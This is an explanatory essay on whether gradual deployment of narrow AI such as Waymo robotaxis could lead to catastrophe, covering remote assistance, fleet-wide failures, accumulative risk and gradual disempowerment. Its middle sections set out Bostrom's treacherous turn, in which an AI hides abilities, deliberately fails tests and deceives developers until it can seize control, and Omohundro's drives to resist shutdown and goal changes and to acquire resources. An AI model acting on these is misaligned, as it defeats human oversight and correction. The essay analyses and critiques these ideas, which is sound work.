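# Whether the gradual deployment of narrow AI leads to catastrophe

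## What the question is and the terms it needs

Companies usually release AI products in small steps. A product starts in one place with one job, and if it works, its maker sells more of it, lets it run with less supervision, or puts it to harder uses. Writers on AI risk disagree about where this leads. Some think it leads to catastrophe through steps that each look sensible at the time. Others think the products are too limited to lead to one, or that the slow pace keeps society safe. All sides use self-driving cars as the standard example.

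Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver in the car. By Waymo's own analysis, these cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, using an older and smaller set of miles, also found fewer crashes in three of four cities. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in December 2025, according to Cyprus Mail, and 4,000 by October 2026. Ramirez's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* gives a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027, based on unnamed sources.

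One observer sees this growth as a step towards catastrophe, because each good year makes it easier to grant broader permission. Another sees only a better taxi. A third sees a safeguard, because engineers and regulators can find faults while the fleet is still small. All three can accept the same mileage figures, so they must disagree partly about what the words mean and partly about facts that a crash count does not settle.

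### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI is a system built and used for one kind of task, such as driving a car or reading medical scans. A general AI is a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people do, including tasks it wasn't built for. Much of the literature calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* makes a similar distinction between machines that excel at automating particular tasks and the project of creating a generally intelligent agent. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses "AGI" for capabilities comparable to human intelligence and "superintelligence" for capabilities beyond it.

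Real systems do not fit neatly into these two categories. A program that looks for tumours in chest scans is close to the narrow end, because it takes one kind of image and reports one kind of finding. A robotaxi also has one job, but that job has no clear limits. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) lists obeying a crossing guard directing traffic and avoiding a swerving vehicle among its cars' ordinary tasks. Driving in a city requires responding to a wide range of human behaviour, though the same software could not draft a letter.

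A bank's customer-service chatbot is harder to classify. Its use is narrower than the robotaxi's, since it only answers questions about accounts. But the bank may well have built it on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. With other instructions, that same model might write computer code or summarise a contract. "Narrow" can therefore describe either the range of tasks people use a system for or the range it could perform, and the two can differ. The scan reader is narrow in both senses, while the chatbot is narrow only in its use.

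A narrow system can still be powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that systems built for a narrow set of tasks will probably raise fewer new problems than flexible and autonomous ones, which is plausible for ordinary products. But Kasirzadeh notes that some writers think a system with extreme abilities in a single domain could threaten humanity's survival.

### Gradual deployment and catastrophe

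Gradual deployment means releasing AI products in small steps, each a little more capable, autonomous or widespread than the last. Waymo, for example, began on surface streets, then tested freeway driving with employees as passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and planned to admit the public next. In Observer's *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What's Next* (2025), Mawakana said the company would "absolutely" slow its expansion if its safety record began to slip. Steps can also be reversed. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, after three of its cars drove into roadworks in one day, and Soha's *Taxi tự lái Waymo bị cấm chạy trên cao tốc* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway driving throughout the United States.

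"Gradual" describes the size of each step but not how quickly the steps follow one another. Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). It is debatable whether a thirty-fivefold increase in six months is still gradual, and this matters for any argument for slow deployment that relies on society having time to adapt.

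In this dispute, a catastrophe is mass death or a lasting breakdown of society on a national scale or larger. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A collapse from which a country recovers after two generations would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. Kasirzadeh instead follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, which would include a future where humanity stayed in charge of a permanently ruined planet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, not only humans.

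How "catastrophe" is defined can decide the argument in advance. Ord reserves the word for a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh objects that many smaller harms from AI could together weaken society until a modest shock brings it down, and calls this accumulative risk. Under Ord's definition, such a decline is not a catastrophe unless it has a decisive moment, however much harm it does in total. Mass death or lasting breakdown can come about either way, and defining catastrophe by these outcomes leaves the question of how it happens to the evidence.

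### How a robotaxi works

A robotaxi carries cameras and, in Waymo's case, radar and laser scanners that measure distance. Its software combines their readings into a three-dimensional model of the surroundings and compares that model with a stored map made in advance. When Waymo announced its plans for Germany in August 2026, Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) described the preparation as mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's published crash data come only from urban roads the company had already mapped.

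The software then predicts where each nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. It plans by choosing a path and a speed that keep clear of those predicted positions, and it repeats both steps continually as new readings arrive. The steering, brakes and motor carry out the plan.

When the situation is ambiguous, the software sends a question to remote assistance, staff who reply from a distance. In Waymo's example, the car meets an odd arrangement of cones at a construction site, and the software sends a query about which lane they are meant to close. An agent looks at live pictures from the car's outside cameras and at the three-dimensional model, can rewind the recording, and replies. In harder cases the agent may tell the car to use a particular lane or draw a path for it. The software keeps driving in the meantime, and it checks any suggestion against current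 conditions before acting on it. In one case Waymo has described, an agent proposed a route and the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for roughly every 43 cars, which is too few to steer the fleet but enough to help it often.

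Companies differ in how much they let remote staff do. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a United States senator, asked seven of them about remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only advise and cannot drive a truck remotely. Tesla told the senator that, as a last resort, its staff may take direct control of a car at no more than 10 miles an hour. The newsletter Changing Lanes says that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use remote driving. Waymo's arrangement is narrower, but Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the company has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they are not full teleoperators.

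Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the cars rely on this help, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The same document cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information. The software is designed to be able to refuse bad advice, as Waymo says, but it did not do so on that occasion.

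A self-driving car that cannot continue safely makes a minimal-risk stop, a programmed response that usually brings the car to a halt. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its cars can pull over in this way without any connection to staff. Engineers call the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticised the term's meaning in the technical standard as ambiguous. The practical difficulty is that a car may halt in the middle of a junction, where it is in the way, rather than at the kerb.

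Cars in one company's fleet also share software, so they tend to share its faults and repairs, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. When floodwater washed one Waymo car off a road in San Antonio, the company had reason to recall others, because they ran the same software and could have made the same mistake. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many units fail at once because they share software, a network or a supplier. A small example occurred in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out the traffic lights. So many cars requested confirmation at once that the replies came late, and stationary robotaxis blocked junctions. Waymo responded with an update for the whole fleet.

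Engineers grade driving systems by how much of the driving they take over. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), a standard from an association of vehicle engineers, has six levels, from 0 for no automation to 5 for full automation. Up to level 2, the human drives and the car only assists. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must take over when it signals. At level 4, as Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains, the system does all the driving within a limited domain and brings the car to a minimal-risk stop by itself. A level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could. Waymo's robotaxis fit level 4 because they drive themselves,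 but only on mapped roads in set cities. Despite its name, the "Full Self-Driving" feature that Tesla sells to private owners requires constant human supervision, so it is level 2 at most.

### Three meanings of "leads to"

The claim that narrow AI leads to catastrophe can mean that narrow products provide resources for developing general AI, which then causes the catastrophe. On this reading, a robotaxi business adds to the danger mainly by training engineers, funding research into perception and planning, creating demand for computer chips and persuading investors that AI is profitable. Waymo alone raised $16 billion in new equity and borrowed $5 billion in 2026. How much of such money or skill reaches general AI is a separate question.

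The claim can also be about trust. People ride safely for years, and regulators approve one extension after another and then, out of habit, approve a later system whose powers were not tested in the earlier deployments. Trust is part of the commercial plan. Claire Sands, a public affairs manager at Waymo, told a San Antonio audience that adoption over the next decade would largely be "driven by trust and experience". That trust may be entirely deserved for taxis, but the worry is that people will accept other systems because of it.

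The claim can also be that the combined effects of narrow AI products cause the catastrophe, without general AI. Fleets, power grids, banks and hospitals might come to depend on systems that fail at the same moment, or many smaller harms might weaken the institutions that would otherwise repair the damage.

Evidence about one of these claims may not bear on the others. If researchers showed that driving software contributes no useful technique to general AI, that would remove much of the case about supply, though the arguments about money and chips would remain. People might still trust the wrong system later, and 20,000 cars might still stop on the same afternoon. Waymo's crash figures show a good record for people to trust. They are also evidence against harm that builds up through individual collisions, but they are a poor guide to fleet-wide failures and have no bearing on where the techniques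 lead.

Some evidence strengthens one claim while weakening another. The San Francisco power cut showed that robotaxis can fail together, and the claim about direct harm depends on such failures happening on a far larger scale. But the public saw it happen, and within days Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, were calling for extra permit requirements for large fleets. People who have seen robotaxis block junctions are less likely to trust them too much. Ten years without an incident would make direct harm look less likely and misplaced trust more likely.

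Two positions in the dispute hold that gradual deployment can lead to catastrophe, one because a good safety record leads people to take a dangerous step, the other because ordinary AI products can together cause a catastrophe without any such step. Two opposing positions hold that current techniques are too limited to lead to general AI and that slow deployment is a safeguard. People who hold these four positions disagree on four questions of fact: whether narrow systems lead to general ones, whether a good safety record predicts later safety, whether failures of deployed systems can become catastrophic, and whether people and institutions can still correct course.

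## The argument that a good safety record leads to a dangerous step

### Bostrom's scenario

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a scenario in which AI systems come to operate trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles over some decades. They mostly work well but have occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic or a military drone firing at civilians. Investigators trace these accidents to errors of judgment by the software. Some people call for tighter regulation, while others want smarter systems with more common sense.

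As AI improves, cars with better software crash less often, and military robots with better targeting kill fewer bystanders. From years of statistics showing this, people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Even the accidents support this conclusion, because each happened because a system understood too little.

Then a group of researchers starts to succeed at building general AI. They test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage, and it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. They release it, and the result is a catastrophe for humanity.

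Bostrom gives five reasons why nobody would listen to a warning at that point. Earlier alarmists had repeatedly and wrongly predicted terrible harm from robots. The data showed that smarter systems were safer. Large industries had a stake in the technology, many people thought national security depended on it, and prestigious scientists had built their careers on it. Researchers had been working towards human-level AI for most of a century and wouldn't stop just before they succeeded. Finally, the new system had passed its own tests.

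Of these reasons, the false alarms, the trend and the test results are evidence that a sensible person would take into account. The scenario therefore doesn't require corrupt regulators or careless engineers. Commercial interests and excitement make a warning easier to dismiss, but people could make the fatal decision by following the evidence they have.

### The argument in steps

The argument can be set out as seven premises, some about institutions and some about the machine:

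1. Among AI products already in use, smarter systems have caused less harm. (Machine)
2. The public, regulators and developers conclude that smarter AI is safer in general. (Institutions)
3. Past false alarms, commercial interests and the momentum of research weaken anyone who disputes this. (Institutions)
4. Developers build a general AI whose goals conflict with human interests. (Machine)
5. While this AI is weak, behaving well serves its goals, so it passes its tests. (Machine)
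6. Its developers trust the record and the tests, and they release it. (Institutions)
7. Once people can no longer stop it, behaving well no longer serves its goals, and it pursues them directly. (Machine)

If all seven hold, the result is an existential catastrophe.

Robotaxis matter only to the first three premises. They give people a reason to trust AI, and the argument doesn't require a car's software to turn against anyone. The tests in premise 5 could mislead developers even in a world without self-driving cars, but the good record gives developers a reason to believe the tests when they might otherwise have been suspicious of a perfect result. Bostrom doesn't estimate the size of this effect and claims only that events could go this way.

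Premises 4 and 7 rest on claims that Bostrom defends elsewhere in the book. Danaher (2015) identifies three of them in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. The first is that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. The second is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about making paperclips. The third is that machines with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources, including those that people need to live.

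### The treacherous turn

Bostrom calls the change in premise 7 a treacherous turn. In the simplest version, an AI understands that its makers would shut it down if they knew its goals, so it cooperates while it is weak. When it becomes strong enough, it stops cooperating, without provocation or warning.

In passages that Danaher quotes, Bostrom suggests that such an AI might also hide some of its new abilities and deliberately fail the harder tests to avoid alarming anyone. It might even accept being shut down if it expected its makers to build another AI with similar goals. In that case, it could malfunction in a way that misled the engineers into trusting the next system more.

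Bostrom also describes a version in which the AI plans no deceit. Suppose its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first, the only way to do this is to be useful, so it answers questions and earns the sponsor money. As it becomes more capable, it does these things better. Then, with its goal unchanged, it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve that goal more reliably.

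This version is harder to guard against in one respect. Even a perfect lie detector would find nothing during the early tests, because the AI would not be lying yet. Developers would need to know what the AI would do with options that neither they nor the AI had thought of. If the AI thought of the electrodes while it was still weak, it might start hiding its plan, and the two versions would then be the same.

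### Why more data would not reveal the danger

Bostrom summarises the problem as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." He calls the point of reversal a pivot. A good safety record might not reveal it.

Let *c* be an AI's capability, in arbitrary units. Suppose the harm from its mistakes is 60/*c*, so it falls as capability rises. Suppose also that the harm the AI does strategically is zero until *c* reaches 10, and 20 × (*c* − 10) after that.

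| Capability | Harm from mistakes | Strategic harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 5 | 40 | 45 |

If society has only used systems with a capability of 6 or less, an analyst will find that 60/*c* fits every observation exactly. For a system with a capability of 12, the analyst will predict a harm of 5, when the true figure is 45. The analyst will also expect each extra unit of capability to reduce harm slightly, when each unit beyond the pivot adds almost 20.

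Collecting more data on the same systems doesn't help. Another billion miles of driving would give a more precise estimate of the harm from mistakes, but strategic harm would still be zero throughout the data. The analyst could draw a curve that fits the points and then bends upwards, but would have no basis in the data for choosing that curve or deciding where it bends.

The example works only because the two kinds of harm have separate causes. If total harm followed a smooth U-shape, such as (10 − *c*)², a careful analyst could see the curve flattening and work out where it would turn. An analyst can't see a pivot coming when the cause of the later harm is absent or hidden at lower levels of capability. Whether this is true of AI depends on what goals the systems have and how they acquire them, which crash statistics don't measure.

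### Why developers would build systems with goals

Premise 4 needs a reason to expect that developers will build machines that pursue goals by themselves. Omohundro's *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014) argues that commercial and military competition will push them to do so.

Part of the pressure to make systems autonomous comes from speed. In *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), Omohundro points out that a system which waits for human approval can act only as fast as a human. This is a serious handicap in high-frequency trading, where milliseconds matter, and in missile defence, where a delay can kill people. He cites a 2010 report in which the US Air Force predicted that humans would be the weakest link in many of its systems by 2030. Autonomous systems are also cheaper to copy than systems that need constant human help. Robotaxi companies have the same incentive,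 since Waymo's small remote staff can serve the whole fleet only because the cars drive themselves.

Competition also favours systems that weigh outcomes. In a series of posts that includes *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), Omohundro imagines designing the control software for Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system. The goal "Prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" leaves out the cost of firing. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles and may fail, while many incoming rockets cost a few hundred dollars and will land in empty fields. The software therefore has to compare the expected harm with the cost of firing. If interceptions succeeded 90% of the time, firing would make financial sense only against a rocket with an expected harm above about $111,000.

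Economists represent such trade-offs with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A rational system chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Omohundro argues that designers of important systems will want to get close to this ideal, because a system whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes act inconsistently.

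He then argues that such systems will develop what he calls drives, which are tendencies that a system acts on unless something in its goals opposes them. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. He sorts its drives into four groups:

- Self-protection: a robot that someone has unplugged wins no games, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It would also resist any change to its goals, such as being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.
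- Resources: more computing power and money would help it win, so it has a reason to break into computers or rob banks.
- Efficiency: better use of its computing power and energy would bring more wins from the same resources.
- Self-improvement: it could win more by redesigning itself, so it has a reason to study its own workings and change them.

The robot could do all of this without malice, because its goal puts no value on human life. Omohundro thinks almost any simple goal would produce the drives, but he allows for exceptions. A page on his site Self-Aware Systems mentions a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

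Iron Dome's missile software, as Omohundro describes it, decides which rockets to shoot at. It can maximise its utility function perfectly without taking into account who might switch it off, because it doesn't represent that possibility and can't act on it. The drives appear only in a system that, like the chess robot, has a model of itself, plans far ahead and considers actions outside its assigned task. Competition for speed clearly produces systems like Iron Dome, but it is less clear that it produces systems like the chess robot.

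Omohundro attributes the difference to computing power. Finding the best possible action by brute force takes roughly *N* × *S*^*N* × *A*^*N* steps, where *N* is the number of moments to plan for, *S* the number of possible sensor readings and *A* the number of possible actions. With ten of each, this is 10²¹ steps, so real systems have to approximate. As designers get more computing power, he expects them to move from systems that only react to systems that learn and deliberate, and then to systems that improve themselves. He adds that a weaker system may have harmful motivations but not yet be able to act on them. If so, its good record would show only that it was weak, as in Bostrom's premise 5.

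Omohundro proposes a way to continue building autonomous systems. Developers would first build limited systems, prove mathematically that they are safe, and use them to help design and check more powerful successors. This is also a gradual path, but each step depends on a proof instead of a good record. A proof could in principle cover situations that nobody has yet observed, which would solve the problem in the table. Omohundro warns that a proof holds only as far as the mathematical model matches the real machine and its surroundings.

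### Why firms would hand over control

In Bostrom's story, researchers make one decision to release the AI. Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, argues that people could hand control to AI voluntarily, through many small decisions, starting with products that are still narrow.

Firms automate work because machines are often cheaper, faster and more accurate than employees. Sotala (2016) notes in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that narrow AI often needs major changes before it can do a new job, so a system that could learn many jobs would be much more profitable. As firms automate the easy tasks, the remaining work increasingly requires flexibility, which strengthens the incentive to develop general AI and then to put it in charge.

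In a companion post, also called *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala considers why the risk of malfunction wouldn't stop this. Large established firms may hold back because they have a lot to lose, but start-ups can then compete by accepting more risk. Trading firms already let software control very large sums. Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault, and Sotala takes the continued use of trading software as a sign that firms will accept such risks if the profit is large enough. The example supports him only in part, because Knight Capital's shareholders bore a loss that a firm could foresee and estimate. Firms might be more cautious if one error could destroy them, though they might also ignore a danger that would fall mainly on other people.

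Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists five reasons why someone might set an AI free:

- to make money or keep up with competitors;
- for criminal or terrorist purposes;
- because they think confining it is wrong;
- because they are confident that it is safe;
- because they are desperate, for example when they are close to death.

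A good safety record strengthens confidence more directly than it strengthens the other reasons. It also makes the commercial reason easier to act on, since a manager who wants to cut staff can point to years without an accident.

People can also lose control of an AI without releasing it. Suppose a company's AI only gives advice, and its advice has always been right. An employee who rejects the advice and turns out to be wrong may lose their job, while one who follows it can blame the AI. Eventually everybody follows the advice, and human approval, though still required, has little effect. Sotala gives the example of military robots that point out snipers to soldiers. If the soldiers always shoot where the robot points, giving the robot a gun would remove only a formality.

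This account makes premise 6 more plausible, because the premise no longer depends on a single reckless decision. On this account, the dangerous step is also harder to recognise, because each transfer of control looks like the one before it and the systems may become general through upgrades to products that people already depend on.

### Objections

A robotaxi's software only plans a path through traffic. It has no wider goals, such as survival, and no use for money. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler distinguishes AI that generates its own goals from AI that is autonomous only in the milder sense that people let it control something. He puts self-driving cars in the second group.

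Bostrom doesn't expect robotaxis to rebel, though this would be a good objection to anyone who does. *Prepare for the rise of the super machines*, a Dazed feature built around his views, describes the AI that drives a car as able to do only that one thing. His argument depends on people drawing the wrong lesson from such systems, and the lesson is wrong because the cars have no wider goals. However, the objection weakens premise 2. If the difference between a car and a general AI is this easy to state, regulators may notice it too and demand separate evidence for the general AI. Bostrom's story shows how people could miss the difference, but it can't establish how likely that is.

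Hooker and Kim raise a related objection to premise 4 in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*. They argue that ethics is part of what it means to be autonomous, so a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical. If this is only a point about the word "autonomous", it offers no protection, because a machine that pursued its goals without ethical limits would be just as dangerous whatever we called it. It is more useful as advice to designers, but they would still have to build an ethical machine and check that they had succeeded. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts parts of the argument and partly because he expects people to reduce the risk, but he thinks the possibility deserves study.

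If a dangerous AI would behave exactly like a safe one, no amount of good behaviour could show that an AI was safe. Danaher compares this argument with sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Critics of religion say that a good God would not allow pointless suffering, and sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to tell which suffering is pointless. In both cases, someone rejects an ordinary inference from how things look to how they are by appealing to a mind far beyond ours.

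Danaher argues that if an AI can hide its intelligence, Google's self-driving car might already be a superintelligence waiting for its chance. He thinks either this is absurd, and Bostrom should revise the idea of a treacherous turn, or it is a real possibility, and people should be far more worried than Bostrom is and shut down AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between these, but he suggests that the debate treats mere possibilities as serious probabilities.

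The dilemma is less stark if evidence comes in degrees. Good behaviour is evidence of safety to the extent that a deceptive AI would be less likely than a safe one to keep it up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is deceptive, and that a safe AI passes every test. If a deceptive AI also passes every test, 300 passes leave the probability at 10%. But if a deceptive AI has a 1% chance of failing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only about a 5% chance of passing all 300. In that case, 300 passes reduce the probability that the AI is deceptive to roughly 0.5%.

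So some evidence of safety still counts under this argument, but behavioural evidence is weakest for the most capable systems, which would make the fewest slips. For a present-day car, evidence about how the software works is enough to dismiss Danaher's example, since a system that plans a path a few seconds ahead can't carry out a long deception. Bostrom also accepts that there may be a period between when an AI first thinks of deceiving people and when it learns to hide this, but he warns that it could be very short.

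**Intelligence may not grow explosively.** Bostrom thinks an AI could become powerful very quickly by improving itself. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines the model behind this claim, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, divided by its resistance to improvement:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Bostrom calls the effort *O* "optimization power" and the resistance *R* "recalcitrance". A more intelligent system can put more effort into improving itself, so *O* rises with intelligence, *I*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that *R* may also rise, because a system will make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows at a steady rate.

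If human researchers give no help and *O* equals *I*, then with *R* fixed at 10, a system at intelligence 100 improves by 10 units per unit of time, and one at 1,000 improves by 100. If *R* is instead 10 + *I*, the rates are about 0.9 and 0.99, and the rate never exceeds 1 at any level of intelligence.

Benthall then asks which case is more realistic for prediction, an ability that most other intelligent tasks depend on. He considers four ways a system could predict better. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting assumptions intelligently without evidence. It could use better data, but it has to get that data from the outside world. A system that only rewrites its own code will therefore soon run into limits.

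He says this isn't a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion. One reason is that companies can supply what the AI can't produce alone. They buy faster chips and collect more data when it is profitable, and successful products provide both money and data. Whether resistance rises therefore depends on markets and factories as well as algorithms.

Slower growth would also delay a treacherous turn without ruling it out. In the table above, a system that gained capability at a steady rate would still pass 10. The delay could still help, because more systems would be capable enough to attempt deception but not to succeed, and people might catch some of them. Sotala adds that an AI that treated a rival as a threat might act early, while its chances were still poor. He also argues that an AI wouldn't need to dominate the world to cause a catastrophe, which he defines as serious damage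 on a global scale with at least ten million deaths. An early attempt could therefore be a catastrophe, but a small failed one would end the good safety record that premise 2 depends on.

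## The argument that ordinary AI products can add up to catastrophe

In Bostrom's scenario, one powerful machine causes the catastrophe. Other writers think that the systems that recommend videos, trade shares, watch streets and answer customers could together ruin a society, even if each one works roughly as its maker intended. Some of these writers expect the harms to weaken a society until it collapses. Others expect no collapse, but think people will slowly lose their influence over institutions that no longer depend on them.

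### How small harms could bring down a society

Kasirzadeh contrasts accumulative risk with decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe directly. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where many emissions, each minor on its own, add up to serious harm.

She explains how this could happen using systems analysis, which treats a society as connected parts and follows a disturbance through them. The disturbance starts small, perhaps as a software fault, and spreads to other parts. It then grows, either because one system builds on another's errors or because the effects return to where they started and make the original problem worse. Eventually the whole system changes abruptly to a different state, like a glass shattering under increasing pressure. People might not recognise the decline because there may be partial recoveries along the way.

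Ordinary AI products affect particular areas of society, such as banking or news, while a superintelligence could affect every area at once. For ordinary products to cause a catastrophe, the harm has to spread from one area to others through the people and institutions they share.

A simple calculation shows why catastrophe could come suddenly. Suppose each failed service, such as a power station or a payment system, causes *k* further failures on average before engineers repair it. If *k* is below 1, ten initial failures lead to 10/(1 − *k*) failures in total, a number that rises faster and faster as *k* approaches 1.

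| Further failures per failure (*k*) | Total from ten initial failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 200 |
| 1 or more | No limit until services run out |

A new harm that raises *k* by 0.1 adds only five failures when *k* is 0.5, but removes any limit on the number of failures when *k* is 0.9. A harm that does little damage in a society with a low *k* could therefore be disastrous in one close to the threshold. Very different harms can raise *k*. Insecure devices give attackers more ways to get from one service to another, while public distrust slows repairs because people ignore official instructions. Unlike Bostrom's pivot, this threshold would be partly visible in advance, because the same small shock would cause increasing damage as *k* approached 1.

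Kasirzadeh sets her scenario in 2040 and calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person, until reasonable public debate is almost impossible. Criminals take over internet-connected household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs, each with its own technology.

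Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable financial markets crash, and riots follow. Governments struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have set people against one another. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors as conditions become more volatile. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

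This account vividly shows how the harms could interact, but it involves a large shock. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society. An attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster even for a healthy one. To judge how much the earlier harms contributed, we would have to imagine the same attack on a society without them. The earlier harms made the difference if that society would have restored power within a month and carried on, but not if the attack alone would have made it collapse.

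Kasirzadeh could reply that the attack itself results from accumulation, since she describes it as the culmination of growing threats to computer security. That makes the scenario more coherent, but it also suggests that poor security might be enough on its own, with job losses and surveillance adding little.

She also doesn't say where the critical threshold lies. She suggests that researchers could estimate it from risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and continuous monitoring, and she wants them to build simulations and check them against historical data. Until they do, nobody can say whether a modern society is closer to the top or the bottom of the table.

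She considers the objection that this makes the idea too complex to be useful. She replies that the world really is this complex, so regulators should monitor how harms in different sectors combine, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This is a good reason to collect the data. But almost any run of bad news could count as accumulation, so evidence can't count against the hypothesis until it includes a measured threshold.

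### How narrow AI could make other disasters more likely

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe that has another cause. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow Ord's term "existential risk factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is war between great powers, which might not destroy humanity by itself but could lead countries to use nuclear or biological weapons.

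The argument relies only on AI that already existed in 2022 or that developers had a clear path to building. One pathway begins with social media. A recommendation system chooses posts that keep users on the site, and posts that make people angry do this well. Users become more polarised, and so do the politicians they elect, who then find it harder to agree on laws against serious dangers. When a pandemic arrives, people who have read false claims about vaccines refuse vaccination, and the disease spreads further. The AI here is a narrow product that helps sell advertising, and it has nothing to do with the origin of the disease.

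AI could also contribute to catastrophe through politics. Countries that compete over AI may become more hostile to each other, which raises the risk of nuclear war and diverts money and attention from other dangers. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of these connections, tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they considered, while surveillance affects only one. They warn that comparisons based on the diagram are speculative, because it doesn't show how large any effect is.

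The right response depends heavily on how much AI raises the risk. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war that permanently ruins humanity's future is 1% this century. If competition over AI raises that chance by a tenth, it adds 0.1 percentage points, and if competition doubles the chance, it adds a full point. AI would be a risk factor in either case.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, such as help in planning disaster responses. So although they give good reasons to think that narrow AI can increase existential risk in some ways, they don't establish that it increases total risk.

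### How people could lose influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which institutions keep working but stop serving people. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the people those systems depended on.

People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think the systems also serve people because they couldn't function without human participation. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy. Companies produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by doing work that somebody needs.

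States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. Culture has also depended on people, because ideas could spread only if people repeated them. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of the world's stories and arguments, such a belief could keep spreading however much harm it did.

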